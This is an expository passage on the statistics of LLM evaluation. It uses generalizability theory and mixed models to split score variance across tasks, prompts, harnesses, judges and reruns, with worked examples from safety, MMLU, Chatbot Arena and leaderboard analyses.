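The same formulas work with harnesses in place of prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalysed 22,198 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models and six harnesses. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If this interaction is independent for each model, the gap between two models in one harness will typically differ by about 5 points from their average gap over all harnesses. The leaderboard's published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Intervals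 that also account for the choice of tasks and harness overlap for all 16 pairs.

### Estimating the components from a pilot

A team rarely knows its variance components in advance. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with human raters, offers a two-stage solution. The team first estimates the components from a pilot study with a small crossed design (a G-study). It then makes a projection (a D-study) by putting those estimates into the formula with other values of $N$, $V$ and $R$.

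The estimates come from comparing averages. The mean square for prompts, $MS_p$, measures how far the prompts' average scores lie from the overall average. The mean square for the interaction, $MS_{tp}$, measures how far each combination of task and prompt lies from what the task and prompt averages predict. Their expected values are

$$E[MS_p] = \sigma_e^2 + R\sigma_{tp}^2 + NR\sigma_p^2, \qquad E[MS_{tp}] = \sigma_e^2 + R\sigma_{tp}^2,$$

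so the team can estimate prompt variance as $(MS_p - MS_{tp})/(NR)$. The other components follow in the same way. Separating the task-by-prompt component from the residual requires at least two runs of some combinations. With only one run of each, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains for the similar case of models and questions, a genuine interaction looks the same as a lucky result.

In practice, most analysts fit a mixed model, which is a regression containing both fixed effects, such as the two models in a comparison, and random effects, whose variances it estimates. In the statistical language R, with the package lme4, the basic version takes one line:

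```r
lmer(score ~ (1 | task) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | task:prompt), data = pilot)
```

Each term in brackets is one variance component, and the residual is added automatically. For a complete crossed design, the results match those from the mean-square method. The mixed model can also handle missing runs. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, deleting 3% of the simulated ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001, out of a total of about 1.6.

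Messing recommends a pilot of at least 30 tasks, three prompts and five repeats, or 450 runs. A pilot of this size can detect a large variance component but can easily miss a small one that matters. With the components from the running example, the expected mean squares are 0.24 for prompts and 0.18 for the interaction. Because three prompts provide little information, $MS_p$ will be smaller than the interaction mean square about half the time, and the estimate of prompt variance will then be zero. The team would conclude that no wording is generally better than another. Even if the team's other estimates were correct, the formula would then select 5,000 tasks with one prompt and give a standard error of 0.6 points, when the true value is 2.1.

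Messing's own check shows a milder form of this problem. When AI judges rated the political leaning of texts, a $16 pilot correctly ranked the main components found by a $75 full experiment. But for ratings on a five-point scale, the pilot underestimated the variance of the average by 25.5%, mainly because it estimated some small components as zero. The pilot data were also a subset of the full data, which makes the agreement look better than it would with fresh runs.

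A safer approach is to run the ten-prompt design from the start and estimate the variance components from it. With 500 tasks and one run per combination, the chance of estimating the prompt variance as zero falls to about 4%. Even then, an estimated standard deviation of 2 points between prompts has a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.2 points. If the team cares only about its own 500 tasks, it can get the standard error of the overall average without a mixed model, by dividing the standard deviation of the ten prompt averages by the square root of ten.

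A Bayesian mixed model, such as the one Luettgau and colleagues propose for small evaluations, combines the data with a prior, which is a stated expectation about the size of each component. This can prevent estimates of exactly zero, but with only three prompts the result will depend heavily on the prior.

Variance components estimated from one model may not apply to another. In Messing's simulations, using a noisy model's components to plan a test of a steadier one gave errors of 127% to 154% in the projected variance. The projection still identified the best improvement about nine times out of ten.

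### Judges in a safety test

One of Messing's experiments with judges uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, which funded the work. Four AI models each answered 36 prompts, and Messing excluded three refusals, leaving 141 answers. Three judging models rated each answer safe or unsafe under five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats, for 50,760 calls in total. Because the answers stayed the same, the experiment measures variation in the grading and not in the models being graded.

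Disagreement between judges about particular answers (the task-by-judge component) accounted for about 44% of the variance in a single verdict. The residual accounted for 28%, general differences between answers for 18%, and each component involving the wording for less than 5%. The judges rated 94% of answers safe, and most of their disagreements were about whether a borderline refusal was good enough.

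When the safety rate is averaged over 141 answers, judges' disagreements about particular answers mostly cancel out, but differences in their general strictness do not. In the full design, differences in strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average, while disagreements about particular answers (the task-by-judge component) made up only 16.7%. Another 12.4% came from the interaction between wording and judge, because changes in wording affected some judges' strictness more than others'.

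That interaction matters far more in an ordinary test with one judge and one wording than in the full design, which averaged it over 15 combinations. Working backward with the formula shows that it would make up more than 40% of the variance of the average in the ordinary test, although it is only about 1% of the variance of a single verdict. The small prompt components therefore don't show that one wording is enough.

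Messing compared 360 possible designs. Using three wordings and three judges on the same 141 answers cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of an ordinary test with one wording and one judge. The full set of five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the ordinary test but cut the error by only another 5%. By my calculation from the published shares, spending the ninefold budget on more answers, with the same judge and wording, would have cut the error by only about 12%. Using more judges and fewer answers cut the error by 9% at no extra cost.

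These projections treat the three judges as a sample of the judges a tester might have used. A team that always uses the same three can treat them as a fixed panel, so their average strictness no longer counts as error. Adding answers is then the best use of the budget, and doubling their number reduces the variance by 38.7%. The report should state that the result applies only to that panel.

A team with only one judge and one wording can't estimate any of this. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the judge's errors are mixed into the differences between answers, and no later calculation can separate them. Repeating the same judgment doesn't separate them either. In a simulated example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, repeated ratings from one configuration agreed almost perfectly, but when prompts and models were counted as sources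 of error, only 74% of the variance in its ratings reflected real differences between the texts. Five repeats raised this to 78%, while four calls divided between two prompts and two models raised it to 88%.

### Questions and wordings in MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing ran three models on 200 MMLU questions, again varying the wording and temperature and repeating each combination eight times. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average, and wording accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy with the four accepted wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%.

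Messing then simulated three ways of spending a limited budget. The first ran every question three times with one wording. The second also used one wording but spent everything on new questions. The third followed the projection, which added questions first and then wordings. The first plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the third's. The second plan did well until it ran out of questions, and then its error stopped falling. The third reached about half that error at the larger budgets by adding wordings.

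The halving must apply only to average accuracy on the study's 200 questions, over the study's own wordings, because the second plan's error stopped falling once it had used every question. Testing more wordings cannot show how a model would do on questions outside that set.

The result can depend heavily on which prompts are included. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it changed the answer format. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Including this wording and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

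### Reporting only the best configuration

Averaging over configurations also makes it harder to inflate a score by choosing among them. If someone tests $K$ equally good configurations and reports only the highest score, the expected gain is

$$E[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)] \times \sigma,$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores across configurations. The first factor is 1.16 for five configurations, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27.

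In the running example, scores from single passes with different prompts on the same 500 tasks have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Reporting the best of ten such scores would therefore raise the result by 3.8 points on average. About 2.8 of those points come from the chosen wording working better on those tasks, and a customer who uses that wording might also get them. The remaining point is luck and would disappear on a rerun.

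Messing applies the formula to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and their votes determine each model's Elo rating. Messing cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that 27 private variants of Llama 4 had competed there before its launch and that only the best score became public. With 4,676 matches in total, selecting the best of 27 equally good variants would be expected to add 45 Elo points if people vote, 56 if one AI judge with one prompt decides, and 32 if the result is averaged over three judges and five prompts. A model with a 56-point lead would win about 58% of matches.

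More matches help only if the configuration is not the main source of noise. At 3,464 votes per model, the projected gain falls to 10 points with human voters and 7 with the averaged judges, but stays at 41 with a single judge and prompt. The 41-point figure assumes that the developer can also benefit from the choice of judge and prompt. If a leaderboard uses the same judge and prompt for every entry, their common effect cancels out and the gain should be smaller.

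### What NIST and the leaderboard analysis add

The relative value of tasks and repeats can differ between parts of one benchmark. NIST fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its summary, *New Report*, includes two sets of BIG-Bench Hard questions with about the same average score, 83%. One set is about small tables of data, and the other is about whether arguments are logically valid. Models were more consistent when repeating a table question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. A tester should therefore put more of the budget into new questions for the tables, while repeats are worth relatively more for the logic problems.

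In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) decomposed the variance in scores for more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which compares open-weight models. The benchmark accounted for the largest share, 43.1%, because some benchmarks are harder than others. These differences in difficulty cancel out when every model takes the same six. The contributor who submitted a model accounted for 8.6% of the variance, its architecture for 4.2% and its type of deployment or later training for 1.9%.

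Much of the contributor's share probably reflects real differences between models, because contributors use different training data and methods. It is easy to mistake for measurement error, but it is a nuisance only to someone who wants to measure the architecture's effect.

The interactions are more useful for planning a test. The published shares add up to about 27% of the variance from differences between groups of models that held across benchmarks, and at most 30% from differences that changed with the benchmark. Results from a single benchmark could therefore reflect both about equally, while averaging over six would reduce the second to 5% or less of the original variance. The analysis can't show how to divide a budget between prompts and repeats, because neither varied in the leaderboard data.

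### Small samples, binary scores and chosen prompts

Estimates based on a few judges or prompts are very uncertain. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the variance in strictness between three judging models was estimated at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The tutorial suggests using six to ten carefully checked wordings, which are easy to produce. Good judges are harder to find, so a team with only three should usually treat them as a fixed panel and limit its claim to those three.

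When scores are pass-or-fail, the variance shares depend on the scale used to calculate them. The usual mixed model uses probabilities, while a logistic one uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Raising a success rate from 98% to 99.5% changes the log-odds by 1.4, but raising it from 50% to 51.5% changes them by only 0.06. When Messing refitted the safety data on the log-odds scale, the task-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87%. The probability scale is the right one for planning the precision of a success rate, but shares are not comparable across scales or across tests with very different success rates.

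Prompts are seldom a random sample. Wordings generated by one language model may be more alike than those different customers would write, which Messing acknowledges can make prompt variance look too small. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends deliberately varying features such as the order of the criteria, the role given to the judge and the output format.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement worth investigating. When Messing's three judges chose between pairs of politically slanted texts, one preferred the first text in 5% to 15% of cases, another in 22% to 34% and the third in 55% to 71%, so their average of 34% does not describe any of them well. In the pilot, the judges chose whichever text came second about 81% of the time, and changing the order reduced this bias but did not remove it.

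Variance components also don't show whether a majority of judges will be right, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) notes. Verdicts that are correct 70% of the time have the same variance as verdicts that are correct 30% of the time, but with enough independent votes, the majority will almost always be right in the first case and wrong in the second. The team needs some human-graded answers to tell which case it has.
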